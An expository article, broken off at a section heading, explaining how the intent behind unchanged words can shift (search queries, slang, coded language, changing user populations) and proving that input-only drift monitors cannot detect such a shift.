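# Semantic drift without statistical drift: why benchmarks miss changes in the intent behind unchanged words

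## Same words, different intent: definitions and a worked example

People who type "earthquake" into a search engine on an ordinary day may want to know what causes earthquakes or how scientists measure them. Just after a major earthquake, many people who type the same word want news, such as where it struck, how bad it is, or whether a relative's town is safe. In *Understanding Temporal Query Dynamics*, Kulkarni, Teevan and colleagues (2011) report that people sought different content with this query before the Haitian earthquake than after it. Similarly, Radinsky, Svore and colleagues (2013) report in *Behavioral Dynamics on the Web* that people who typed "japan" after the March 2011 earthquake were more likely to click government-related results than people who typed it before.

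Search engines, moderation filters and language models that answer customers' questions all receive words and have to guess the purpose behind them. If the purposes change but the words don't, software that monitors the incoming text detects no change, and the system gets the same score on an old test set even though fewer people are now asking the question it answers. Several research fields have encountered this problem under different names, so this section starts with definitions.

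The *input*, x, is only the text that a system receives. For the search engine, it is the string "earthquake", without the date, the user's town or the previous query. Some systems do receive such context, and counting it as part of x changes which shifts show up in the input. The *intent*, z, is what the sender means or wants by the input. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers infer it from clicks or a reader's judgement, or ask the sender. The *right response*, y, is the label or answer that is correct for the input, given the sender's intent.

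A *benchmark* is a set of inputs, each paired with an answer that counts as correct, the *reference label*. A system's score is the share of inputs on which its answer matches the label. A benchmark is a *fixed test set* if its makers collected the inputs and labels once and everybody reuses them unchanged. In a fixed test set, the reference label for "earthquake" records what an annotator took the query to mean on the day of labelling, whereas y depends on what the person typing it wants today. A careful annotator can make the label match y at the start, but y can change afterwards while the label stays the same.

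### Covariate shift and concept shift

P(x) is the share of all inputs that consist of the text x. If 3 queries in every 10,000 are "earthquake", then P("earthquake") is 0.0003. P(y|x), where the vertical bar means "given", is how often y is the right response when somebody sends x. If 7 in 10 people who type "earthquake" today want news, and a news report is the right response for them, then P(news report | "earthquake") is 0.7.

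Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define covariate shift as a change in P(x) but not P(y|x) (a covariate is an input variable), and concept shift as a change in P(y|x) but not P(x). Monitoring software measures changes in P(x), or *statistical drift*. Concept shift in this strict sense involves no statistical drift.

They also mention the case where both change at once, but set it aside as rarer and too hard to solve at present. The two search queries above belong to that case, since "earthquake" and "japan" also spiked in popularity, so it may be less rare than they suggest, at least in web search. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses a broader definition, in which "real concept drift" is any change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. Its example is a reader who follows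 a stream of property news. While she looks for a flat, articles on dwelling houses are relevant to her and articles on holiday homes are not. After she buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the reverse is true, though the stream of articles has not changed.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the definition above only for problems in which the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, they define concept shift as a change in P(x|y) while P(y) stays constant. Messages arguably belong to the second kind, since a person first means to insult and then picks the words. P(y|x) is still the practical quantity to examine, because the system receives x and has to choose a response from it.

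### Splitting concept shift by intent

P(y|x) lumps together everybody who sends the same text. To separate them, sort the senders of x by intent, ask for each group how often y is the right response, and average the results, giving each group its share as weight. With t for the period:

P_t(y|x) = Σ_z P_t(y|x,z) · P_t(z|x)

The symbol Σ_z means a sum over all intents. P_t(z|x) is the share of people sending x in period t who mean z. P_t(y|x,z) is the probability in period t that y is the right response to x when the intent is z. A change in either factor can cause concept shift, but the two causes are quite different.

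Take the question "Who is the prime minister?" After an election the askers want what they wanted before, the name of the person in office, and that name is now another one. A shop that shortens its returns period does the same to "Can I still send this back?" Here P_t(y|x,z) has changed and the mix of intents has not. *Intent shift* is the opposite case, in which the right response to each intent stays put and only the mix moves, while P(x) stays the same. The first factor then loses its time index:

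P_t(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) · P_t(z|x)

An intent shift does not always produce a concept shift. Some people type "weather tomorrow" to decide whether to carry an umbrella, others to decide whether to have a picnic. The same forecast serves both, so the proportion of each group can change without harm. Such a change becomes a problem when the intents behind a text call for different responses.

The split is less clean than the formula suggests, because whether an intent has changed can depend on how it is described. Dumais (2012), in *Temporal Dynamics and Information Retrieval*, gives the query "U.S. Open", for which different results are relevant in June, when the golf tournament takes place, and in September, when the tennis tournament ends. If the intent is "results of whichever tournament is on", only the answer changes, but if "golf" and "tennis" are separate intents, the mix of intents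 changes. A reasonable test is what the senders would say they meant. Most would name a sport, whereas a person asking for the prime minister has no particular name in mind. Work on search also separates changing answers from changing intents. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Temporal Dimensions in Natural Language Queries* treats the way answers change over time as its own dimension, which earlier classifications by temporal intent had left out.

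Machine learning has long had a concept similar to z. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey, uses the term "hidden context" for information that the learner has no access to. Its example is climate change, which makes a model's predictions worse and worse if the model does not account for it. The survey adds that usually nobody can express the hidden context in a form that would help the learner.

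Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) give the closest formal counterpart to the decomposition in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*. They study data that fall into unrecorded subgroups whose proportions differ between training and deployment. If the subgroup influences everything one can observe, the usual assumptions of covariate shift fail, and so do those of label shift, in which only the frequencies of the labels change. They prove that one can still recover the best predictor by using extra variables that carry information about the subgroup in the original data, together with unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Under an intent shift, those unlabelled inputs don't help, because they have the same distribution as the old ones and so carry no information about the changed proportions.

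### The running example

A platform runs a moderation classifier that labels short messages "insult" or "harmless". One message in ten contains the word w. When the platform built the classifier, people almost always used w in a friendly way, and the classifier labels every message containing w "harmless". It labels 92% of the other messages correctly. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

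At first, 5% of the messages containing the word w are insults. After w acquires a hostile use, 60% are. People still send the same texts, each as often as before, so P(x) has not changed. The rule for what counts as an insult has not changed either. For simplicity, we assume that the share of insults at each stage is the same for every text containing w.

| Messages | Share of traffic | Right at first | Right later |
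|---|---|---|---|
| Without w | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| With w | 10% | 95% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 92.3% | 86.8% |

The bottom row is the accuracy in use, the share of all messages that the classifier labels correctly:

- at first: 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.828 + 0.095 = 0.923
- later: 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.828 + 0.040 = 0.868

A fall of 5.5 percentage points looks moderate because most messages do not contain w. Among those that do, errors are now twelve times as common. Per thousand messages overall, 60 insults containing w now get through, up from 5.

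In the decomposition, a text containing w has one of two intents, friendly or hostile. In both periods, the right response to a friendly message is "harmless" and the right response to a hostile one is "insult". Only the mix of intents has changed, from 95% friendly and 5% hostile to 40% friendly and 60% hostile, so P(harmless|x) has fallen from 0.95 to 0.40.

Retraining would recover only part of the loss. With 60% insults, the best single label for messages with w is now "insult", and a classifier that switched to it would be right on 60% of them and on 88.8% of all traffic. It could not get back to 92.3%, because the text alone is no longer enough to tell friendly senders from hostile ones. If the share of insults had stopped at 40%, the old label would still have been the best one, and keeping it would also have given 88.8% accuracy. Gama and colleagues remark that, for prediction, only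 changes that affect the decision call for adaptation. In this example that happens when the share of insults passes one half, well after users start to feel the damage.

The example depends on one text having different right responses on different occasions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that existing theories exclude this by assuming a single correct label for each input, which leaves out label noise and hidden confounders (unrecorded factors such as intent). They allow the label to vary and propose measures of covariate shift and concept shift. If the inputs have the same distribution in both periods and an optional smoothing term is switched off, the covariate shift is zero, and the concept shift is the average over inputs of the distance between the old and new mixes of right responses. For the moderation classifier, counting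 the two labels as one unit apart, that is 0.10 × |0.60 − 0.05| = 0.055, which equals the 5.5 points of lost accuracy. The two figures match because the classifier answers "harmless" every time, so its accuracy falls by the full difference. Estimating this number from data requires labels from both periods.

Suppose instead that intents stay at 95 and 5, but the platform bans the word regardless of intent. Every message with w now calls for removal, the classifier is wrong on all of them, and accuracy drops to 82.8%. This is also concept shift with unchanged inputs, but it comes from the other factor, the right response to a known intent. A fall in accuracy does not show which factor changed. The platform knows about the ban because it wrote it, and can correct its labels the same afternoon, whereas the new use of w spread among senders without any announcement.

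### What the fields call it

The rough correspondences are these:

| Field | What people observe | What lies behind it | Name for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | features, covariates | hidden context, latent subgroup | concept shift, real concept drift |
| Web search | query | query intent, information need | change in query intent |
| Linguistics | word form | sense | semantic change |
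| Psychometrics | answer to a test item | ability or trait | loss of measurement invariance |

Even within machine learning, the terminology is inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found half a dozen terms for the general idea that training and test data differ, including "fracture points" and "changing environments". They also quote Cieslak and Chawla's definition of covariate shift, which nearly reverses the usual meaning by having P(y|x) change with a hidden variable.

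Search researchers have perhaps the most convenient vocabulary, because they distinguish the query from the information need that prompted it. *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) describes what can change in a search benchmark over time, including updated documents, lost relevance, and changes in how users understand their own information needs.

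Linguists study a narrower phenomenon called semantic change, in which a word gains, loses or alters a sense, as w did when it became an insult. Semantic change can cause an intent shift, but many intent shifts happen without it. "Earthquake" meant the same thing before and after the disaster in Haiti, and only what people wanted to read about it changed. Psychometrics, the science of testing people, has a related concept called measurement invariance. A test item has this property if it relates to the measured ability in the same way in every group or period. An item may lose it if a later generation reads the wording differently.

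"Semantic drift" already has too many uses to be a clear name for changes in the intent behind unchanged words. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) applies it to any divergence in meaning between two samples of text, and distinguishes it from drift in vocabulary and in sentence structure. In one of the paper's examples, the same sentence, "That salamander is sick!", can mean that the animal is ill or that it is very cool. Software engineers use the term for data whose meaning changes while its structure stays the same.

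In other papers, semantic drift refers to changes in what models write. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) define it as generated text moving away from the prompt's subject and becoming less relevant, coherent or truthful as it goes. They had the language model LLaMa2-70B write 500 short biographies and found that correct facts tended to come first and wrong ones later. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on keeping models aligned while they improve themselves, uses the term for a change in the meaning or intent of a model's outputs despite a similar surface form. This is similar to intent shift, but it occurs in the outputs rather than the inputs.

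In *Semantic Substrate Dynamics Theory*, Russell (2026) complains that separate lines of work use "drift" for different quantities, and proposes a common mathematical framework. The framework has no empirical results so far. "Semantic drift without statistical drift" is only a description, not an established term in any of these fields.

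## How the intent behind the same words changes

In the moderation example, w appears in 100 of every 1,000 messages throughout, while the insults among those 100 rise from 5 to 60, so the friendly uses must fall from 95 to 40 at the same rate. This keeps the example simple, but real words seldom change so neatly. If the friendly uses had stayed at 95 and the insults had been added to them, a 60% share would have required 142.5 insults, and w would have gone from 10% of messages to about 21%, an increase that any word-counting software would detect.

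More generally, suppose that the old uses of a word continue unchanged and the share of the new intent rises from s₀ to s₁. The number of messages containing the word then grows by the factor

(1 − s₀) / (1 − s₁)

which is 0.95 / 0.40 = 2.375 in the example. A small change of intent hardly shows (going from nothing to 5% adds about 5% to the count), whereas a large one is conspicuous unless the new uses displace old ones. A pure intent shift, in which the count does not move at all, is therefore a limiting case. How close a real case comes to it depends largely on the cause, and there are four main ones: events, new senses, codes, and turnover among the people who write.

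A change in a word's frequency shows that the input distribution P(x) has changed, but a steady frequency doesn't show that P(x) has stayed the same, because the words around that word can still change.

### Events and seasons

The finding about "earthquake" comes from a study in which Kulkarni and colleagues followed queries for ten weeks. They used query logs to measure how often people typed each query, and crawled the Web daily to record what the pages contained. From time to time, human raters also judged how relevant the pages were to the queries.

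All three are needed because a page can become more or less relevant when either its text or what searchers want changes. The text of the New York Times changes, so it is about earthquakes only after a major one, whereas Wikipedia's article on earthquakes is always about them. If raters start to find the Wikipedia article less useful for the query while its text stays the same, searchers probably now want something else. Clicks alone would not show which had changed, because pages change so often. Dumais reports on a crawl that revisited 55,000 pages every hour for more than 18 months. Of the pages that people visited, 66% changed, and 63% of those changed every hour.

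Kulkarni and colleagues then looked for signs of a change of intent that a search engine could detect without asking users. They identified several features that classify how a query's popularity changes over time. Some queries spike, such as "earthquake", while others stay fairly constant, such as "youtube". When these features occurred together with changes in the content of the results, they were a good indicator that the intent had changed. Search engines can easily collect data on both. However, the method depends on changes in popularity, which are a form of statistical drift, so it can't detect a change of intent when a query's volume stays flat.

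Other research on search logs also starts from jumps in a query's popularity. Subasic and Castillo (2013) analysed a year of web and news searches, comparing users' behaviour during a sudden burst of a query with their behaviour before and after it. Researchers who look for changes of intent where popularity jumps will mostly find changes that come with a jump, so we cannot use their results to estimate how often intent changes without one. Syed, Slivkins and Mishra (2010), in *Adapting to the Shifting Intent of Search Queries*, noted that no study had measured exactly how large the problem was.

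One example is the search query "independence day", which usually refers to the American holiday but abruptly came to refer to a film when it was released in the first week of July 1996. People had reason to look up the holiday that week anyway, so an operator who saw the query's volume rise could easily have attributed it to the holiday.

Seasonal changes are slower and more predictable. The query "U.S. Open" means golf in June and tennis in September, and whether its volume changes along with its intent depends on which dates one compares. Few people presumably type it in January, so both volume and intent change between January and June. Between the week of the golf and the week of the tennis, the volume might be much the same while the sport is different. Dumais gives no volumes, so this is a guess, but it suggests that the intent behind a query about a recurring event can change between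 two well-chosen dates with almost no change in volume.

Dumais also describes how the intent behind searches for March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, changes within weeks. Before the tournament, people want schedules and tickets. During it they want live scores, and afterwards they turn to general pages such as Wikipedia's.

Earlier tests by the same group had left such changes out. In one experiment, the researchers crawled 2.5 million documents for 18,000 queries every week for ten weeks, but had people judge the relevance of each document only once. To justify this, they singled out 2,000 queries whose senders were looking for a particular site, and assumed that those judgements would hold over time. A later experiment used four months of queries and clicks, and treated users' behaviour as the standard. Clicks are also a flawed record of intent, because they accumulate.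 For the query "sigir", the name of an annual conference, the search engine ranked pages from past years above the current one, since people had had more time to click on and link to them.

Ambiguous queries offer evidence that doesn't start from bursts. Somebody who types "jaguar" may mean the animal, the car or an operating system, and researchers can track the popularity of each meaning separately. Those outside the search companies seldom have query logs, so Zhou, Whiting and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Temporal Intent Variability on Diversity Evaluation*, used page views of the relevant Wikipedia articles. An article's share of the views roughly stands in for P(z|x). They examined tests that reward a search engine for putting the most popular meaning first and that treat this popularity as fixed. They argued that it changes for many topics, and used simulations to show that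 the changes affect the test results.

In his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Dynamics in Information Retrieval*, Whiting (2015) found that recurring and one-off events change the most likely meaning of an ambiguous query over periods from hours to months. He also found that time strongly affects what users expect for a considerable proportion of queries. Even a query with only one meaning can serve several purposes. For "party planning", Whiting uses Google Trends data to plot the popularity of six possible intents.

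Page views are an imperfect substitute because a reader may reach the article on jaguars through a link from one on rainforests, without typing "jaguar". But they do allow a check on frequency. If total views across all the meanings stay level while each meaning's share changes, interest has shifted from one meaning to another without a spike in the total.

### New senses of old words

An earthquake can change what people want to know when they search for a word, even though the word's meaning stays the same. Sometimes a word also gains a new sense. Companies can cause this on a date they choose, as Microsoft did when it named a tablet Surface. People who typed "surface" after that often wanted the tablet, but years of accumulated clicks were still on results about table tops. More often, a new sense spreads from one speaker to the next.

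In British English, "gammon" means cured ham. During the 2010s, people on the British left began to use it as an insult for red-faced, indignant, middle-aged men, usually supporters of Brexit, because of the colour of the meat. The insult became widely known after the 2017 general election, and the dictionary publisher Collins included it in its list of words of the year in late 2018. The message "The pub was full of gammon" can now describe the food or insult the customers. An annotator who labelled it in 2010 would have thought only of the food.

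Britons kept eating gammon, so the insult added to the word's use in recipes. By the formula above, the word must have become more frequent wherever the insult took hold, which makes this a mixed case. Even so, someone watching the word count might have mistaken the increase for a seasonal one, because gammon is a Christmas dish in Britain and talk of it presumably goes up every December.

A place on a publisher's list shows that a sense has spread, but not what share of the word's uses have that sense. Measuring that share requires somebody to read the uses one by one. For *The SlangTrack Dataset* (Aloraini, Nenadic and colleagues, 2026), annotators did this with English words that have both a slang sense and an ordinary one. "Salty", for example, can describe soup or, in slang, somebody who is bitter about losing a game. The annotators marked each occurrence of a word in texts from Twitter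 and a historical corpus as slang or not.

Earlier datasets took their slang and ordinary language from different places, such as slang dictionaries and news articles, so a program could do well on them by recognising slang words as a category. When the same word appears in both its slang and ordinary senses, the program has to work out which one the writer meant.

Programs do this moderately well. The best one Aloraini and her colleagues tested was a fine-tuned language model, BERT-large, with added information about sentiment and emotion. It reached an F1 score of 72% on slang uses and 92% on ordinary ones. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true cases that the program finds.

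Errors of this size would distort an attempt to track a new sense automatically. Suppose a program recognises 72% of the slang uses and wrongly flags 7% of the ordinary ones, which would produce roughly those two scores if a fifth of the uses were slang. When the true share of slang is s, the program reports

0.72 · s + 0.07 · (1 − s) = 0.07 + 0.65 · s

A rise from 5% to 60% would look like a rise from 10% to 46%. One can correct for this as long as the error rates stay the same. They probably won't for a sense that appeared after the program was trained, because the program has had no examples of it, and the measured rise would then be even smaller.

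### Coded use

Sometimes a group deliberately gives a word a second meaning that it would rather outsiders did not understand. This makes P(z|x) especially hard to measure, because the people who know the meaning have little interest in explaining it to an annotator.

Much coded language is not intent shift, because it changes the text. A respelled word is a new string, so P(x) changes as soon as people start using it. For *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts between October 2025 and May 2026. Two annotators marked the coded expressions, and the researchers sorted these into eleven classes by how the writer had hidden the meaning. In one class, "conventional sign reassignment", an existing word or sign keeps its form and gets a new meaning, so these cases can be studied separately from those that change the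 text.

When its prompt contained no list of classes, GPT-5.4 recognised 56% of the 128 posts in that class as coded, and 80% of the 151 posts with altered spelling. When the prompt described all eleven classes, the figures rose to 71% and 94%. Firoozfar and colleagues concede that this improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the prompt and the grouping of the posts use the same scheme. With the descriptions, the model also wrongly marked more expressions as coded. In both conditions, it recognised a smaller share of the codes that leave P(x) unchanged. The researchers also point out that recognising a code does not reveal why somebody used it. Vulnerable people use codes to talk about sensitive subjects, but people who want to harass others use them too.

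Chinese has many words that sound alike, which makes double meanings easy to create. In a restaurant review, the characters for "fried chicken" can mean fried chicken or stand for the similar-sounding word for "super". Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied such expressions in Chinese reviews of American businesses on Google Maps. They started with 23 known examples, searched for reviews that used them, added any new expressions they found to the list, and repeated the process until they found no more. They read and labelled the resulting 7,744 reviews and found coded language in 900 of them.

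Five language models reached F1 scores between 0.46 and 0.78 when asked only whether a review was coded. Naming the type of code was harder. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best detector, scored 0.47 on reviews in which the coded phrase is also a normal phrase, like the one for fried chicken, and 0.59 on those in which the characters make no sense when read literally. Scores were even lower for emoji codes and codes that work across two languages, but these types were rare, with 55 cases in total.

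Unlike most texts, reviews come with a star rating from the writer, which is separate evidence of what the writer meant. Wan and colleagues checked that the ratings and the intended meaning generally agree. They then had the five models guess the rating from the text, and all five made larger errors on coded reviews than on ordinary ones. GPT-5-mini's mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between guess and rating) was 0.52 on ordinary reviews and 0.68 on coded ones. The error on coded reviews fell to 0.55 when the researchers replaced the codes with their meanings, as one would expect if the model had misunderstood only the code. But DeepSeek-V3.2's error was 0.80 before decoding and 0.82 after, so this explanation does not fit every model.

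Coded reviews are also rare. Wan and colleagues found 19 in a first sample of 5,391 restaurant reviews, or 0.35%, whereas they make up 12% of the finished dataset. The difference matters to anyone using a detector to measure how common a code is. On the detection task, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.79. If those figures apply to the dataset as a whole, the model wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary reviews. In 10,000 typical restaurant reviews, it would find 28 of the 35 coded ones but also flag about 310 ordinary ones, so only one flag in twelve would be correct.

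Extremist forums also have their own coded language, and more of it. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied 19.4 million posts from Incels, a misogynist forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. They used a statistical method to pick 3,050 candidate words for each forum. An expert on each forum then read ten posts containing each word and decided whether it belonged to the group's own language. This gave 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. Of seven language models given the same task, Llama-3.3 did best, with F1 scores of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront.

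Part of the difference comes from spelling. Members of the Incels forum build many new words from a few recurring parts, and without those words the forum's score drops to 71.0%. The drop matters because new words change P(x), while an old word can gain a new meaning without changing it.

The researchers also had Llama-3.3 define the words, and it did much better when the prompt included examples of their use. For Incels, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the prompt explained only what in-group language is, and 90.3% were correct when it also gave full instructions and ten posts containing the word. For Stormfront, which relies more on acronyms and symbols, 73.5% were correct with the ten posts.

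Examples can also mislead, as they did with "apache", which refers to a transphobic meme. All ten sample posts happened to be about actual helicopters. The same forum uses the word in both its ordinary and coded senses, so classifying "apache" as part of the group's language doesn't establish what it means in a given post. Models newer than Llama-3.3 may do better, but GPT-5.4 scored only 56% on reassigned words, which suggests that the difficulty remains.

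If a model helps to write the reference labels, toxic comments in a code that it does not know can be labelled harmless. For *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) compiled 53,622 comments posted on French forums between 2011 and 2025. GPT-4o-mini first assessed each comment without the surrounding conversation. Comments that it judged harmless, or scored at 3 out of 10 or lower for toxicity, were automatically labelled "non-toxic". About 90% of the comments were labelled this way, and a native speaker labelled the rest. On a test set of 1,388 comments, half of them toxic, the most accurate existing model was GPT-4o-mini itself, at 87%. This figure covers all kinds of toxicity, including open insults, so it does not show how well the model recognises coded language.

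If an insult is in a code that GPT-4o-mini doesn't know, the comment will get a harmless label that no person has checked, and any model that later misses the insult will be counted as right. To address such worries, Delaval and colleagues compared the automatic rule with human judgement on a sample of 500 comments and found complete agreement, with a margin of two percentage points. They also argue that the tested models differ only on the comments that a person labelled, so GPT-4o-mini gained no advantage from helping to label the data. Both points are fair for ordinary insults, but the check can only reveal codes that the annotators know. Fewer than 5% of the comments in the corpus are toxic, so even a small number of missed ones could be a noticeable share of the toxic comments.

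How quickly coded meanings come and go is poorly measured, although everyone who studies them describes rapid turnover. Wan and colleagues found 184 coded expressions, 111 of which occurred only once. They explain that a code hides less as more people learn it, which pushes its users to invent another. But their reviews end in 2022, de Kock and colleagues did not account for the effect of time, and the French test gives a single score for fourteen years of comments. Measuring the speed would require labeling uses of the same words year by year.

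When a common word takes on a coded meaning, the change can be nearly invisible in frequency counts. "Fob" is a derogatory term for immigrants and also an object on a key ring. On a general platform, where most people use the word for the object, a few hostile uses would barely change the count. The methods of finding cases also favour the visible ones. De Kock and colleagues began with words whose patterns of use stood out statistically, and Wan and colleagues with expressions that people had already spotted. Both collections would miss a code that left no trace in the statistics and that no outsider had noticed.

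### A change in who is writing

The mix of intents can also change when nobody alters their habits. If two groups use a word differently and one of them grows, the word will mean something else on average. To see this, split the senders of a text into groups:

P(z|x) = Σ_g P(z|x,g) · P(g|x)

P(z|x,g) is the share of group g's senders of x who mean z, and P(g|x) is the share of all senders of x who belong to group g. The second factor can change while the first stays the same for every group.

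A change in who writes the messages is enough to produce the whole shift in the moderation example. Suppose long-standing members of the platform never use w as an insult, and newcomers use it as one 80% of the time. Newcomers write 1/16 of all messages at first and 3/4 later. If both groups use w in a tenth of their messages, w appears in 10% of all messages before and after, but the share of those messages that use it as an insult rises from 1/16 × 0.80 = 5% to 3/4 × 0.80 = 60%.

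The frequency of w stays constant only because both groups use it equally often. The next table shows what happens if newcomers use it less or more than long-standing members, who always put it in 10% of their messages.

| Newcomers' messages containing w | w in all traffic, at first → later | Insults among messages with w, at first → later |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.7% → 6.3% | 2.6% → 48% |
| 10% | 10% → 10% | 5% → 60% |
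| 20% | 10.6% → 17.5% | 9.4% → 69% |

In the first row, the word is used less often but with increasingly hostile intent. An operator who checks only words that are becoming more common would miss this change.

Of the four causes, this one leads most naturally to a pure intent shift, because the newcomers' messages replace some of the messages others used to send. A perfectly pure case is still unlikely, since newcomers tend to bring new topics, names and spellings, so P(x) as a whole will change even if the frequency of w does not. Monitoring software may well raise an alarm, but the alarm would not identify w.

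A platform can classify messages more accurately if it uses the sender's identity as well as the text. With the later mix, the best single label for messages containing w is "insult", which is right 60% of the time. A classifier that also had the sender's group could label these messages "harmless" when they come from long-standing members, which is always right, and "insult" when they come from newcomers, which is right 80% of the time. Its overall accuracy would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 85%. But the same sentence would then pass or fail depending on who wrote it, which many platforms would find hard to defend, although users make this distinction all the time, as with slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed.

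Groups use the same words differently, and the groups using a platform can change. Delaval and colleagues warn that the slang in the forum they studied, which is partly that of a youth subculture, may not carry over to other platforms or to speakers in Québec and West Africa. If a French platform opened to users in those regions, its inputs could contain the same words with different intentions.

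The people using the same words also change over time. In the data that de Kock and colleagues collected, 97,430 people have posted on Stormfront since 2001, but only 1,784 of them, fewer than 2%, posted in 2024.

No study yet shows a word's meaning shifting because its users have changed. Some familiar cases may be unnoticed examples. After an earthquake, the people who used to search "earthquake" to learn about causes may now want news. It is just as possible that people with relatives in the area, who had never typed the query before, now outnumber them. The two cases look alike in a search log's totals.

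To tell them apart, one can split the change in P(z|x) into two parts:

ΔP(z|x) = Σ_g ΔP(z|x,g) · P̄(g|x) + Σ_g P̄(z|x,g) · ΔP(g|x)

Δ is the change between the two periods, and a bar marks the average of the two. The first sum is the part of the change due to people changing their usage, and the second is the part due to the changed mix of people. In the newcomer example with equal word use, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.80 × (0.75 − 0.0625) = 0.55, the full 55 percentage points. The calculation requires labelled uses from both periods and a record of who wrote them. The posts that de Kock and colleagues gathered include user IDs and dates, so for a word like "apache" only the labels of the individual uses are missing.

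## Why monitoring the inputs cannot detect a pure intent shift

Few platforms have labelled uses of a word from two periods, but all have the incoming text. Most monitoring software therefore compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm when they differ too much. This often works because many problems begin with a change in the inputs. But a pure intent shift does not change the distribution of inputs, so no statistic computed from them can detect it, however much unlabelled data is available.

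### How a drift monitor works

In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) analysed ten programs that look for drift without labels. Most such programs compare a reference window of data from a stable period with a window of the most recent data. They may first simplify the data, for example by grouping similar inputs into clusters. They raise an alarm if the calculated difference between the windows passes a threshold.

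Some programs keep the reference window fixed at the start of the stream. Others move it along behind the recent window, so a slow change may never trigger an alarm. Lukats and colleagues explain that larger windows make a program less sensitive to noise but slower to react.

A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, sort the inputs into bins, and let p_i be the share of the reference window in bin i and q_i the share of the current window:

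PSI = Σ_i (q_i − p_i) · ln(q_i / p_i)

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The sum is zero only when every share is the same in both windows. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives 0.2 as the usual alarm threshold in industry.

The moderation platform can sort messages into two bins, those with w and those without it. The table compares the pure shift with the previous section's case, in which the friendly uses continue and insults are added.

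| Messages | Reference share | Share after pure shift | Term | Share with insults added | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With w | 10% | 10% | 0 | 20.9% | 0.080 |
| Without w | 90% | 90% | 0 | 79.1% | 0.014 |
| PSI | | | 0 | | 0.094 |

The first term on the right, for instance, is (0.209 − 0.100) × ln(0.209 / 0.100) = 0.109 × 0.737 = 0.080. The pure shift gives a PSI of exactly zero, although accuracy has fallen from 92.3% to 86.8%. Even in the other case, where w has doubled in frequency and accuracy has dropped to 81.1%, the index is less than half the usual threshold, so a plain count of w would have been more useful.

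The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic applies to a single numerical feature, such as message length. For each value of the feature, it compares the share of messages at or below that value in the two windows, and the result is the largest gap. If messages with w score 1 and all others score 0, the gap in the right-hand case is 0.109. With 1,000 messages in each window, a gap above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level, so this test would raise an alarm where the PSI did not.

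For data with many features, such as text that a model has turned into lists of numbers, there is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a function k that measures how similar two inputs are. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, describe an estimate of its square that works as follows, with x and x′ from one window and v and v′ from the other:

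MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(v, v′) − 2 · average k(x, v)

If the inputs in one window resemble each other more than they resemble those in the other window, the result is positive.

Software for monitoring text often combines several of these steps. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Fiddler AI used for 18 months. A language model converts each text into a vector, a clustering algorithm divides the reference vectors into groups, and the system measures how much the share of texts in each group has changed. The researchers tested it partly by changing the mix of topics in newsgroup posts, and found that newer language models generally made it more sensitive than older methods did. However, a fixed model always gives the same text the same vector, so greater sensitivity to what a text says does not help when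 only the sender's purpose is different.

### The proof

Let X be all the messages in a window, and let T be any rule that turns them into a number. Let A be any set of readings, such as all those above the alarm threshold. Then

P_t(T(X) ∈ A) = P_t(X ∈ B)

where B is the set of all windows for which T gives a reading in A. The two sides are equal by definition, since the reading is in A exactly when the window is in B. The right-hand side is the probability of receiving certain texts, which depends only on the distribution of the inputs. If this distribution is the same in both periods, an alarm is exactly as likely after the shift as before it, whatever has happened to P(y|x).

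The rule T can be a word count or a neural network with billions of parameters. It can also involve chance, for example by checking a random sample of messages, as long as the random choices are independent of the senders' intents.

MMD shows the result directly. If both windows come from the same distribution, the three averages have the same expected value, a, and a + a − 2a = 0. Other statistics are zero only when computed from the full distributions, because two samples always differ a little. With two bins and 1,000 messages per window, the PSI is about 0.002 on average when nothing has changed, and it is still about 0.002 after a pure intent shift.

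The proof requires the distribution of the whole window to stay the same. It isn't enough for each text to be as common as before. Suppose that w used to be scattered evenly through the day, but now arrives in bursts because users gang up on one person at a time. The daily count could stay the same, but a monitor that tracked the order of the messages could detect the change. Sanderink (2026) draws this distinction in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* and reserves "strict concept shift" for cases in which the joint distribution of all the inputs is unchanged.

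The result also depends on what counts as input. In the earlier example in which newcomers replaced long-standing members, the text looked the same, but the newcomers' share of messages rose from 1/16 to 3/4. If the platform treats account age as part of x, this is a large statistical drift, with a PSI of 2.6. The platform would learn from the alarm that its users had changed, but not that they meant something else by w.

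### Confidence, outputs and disagreement

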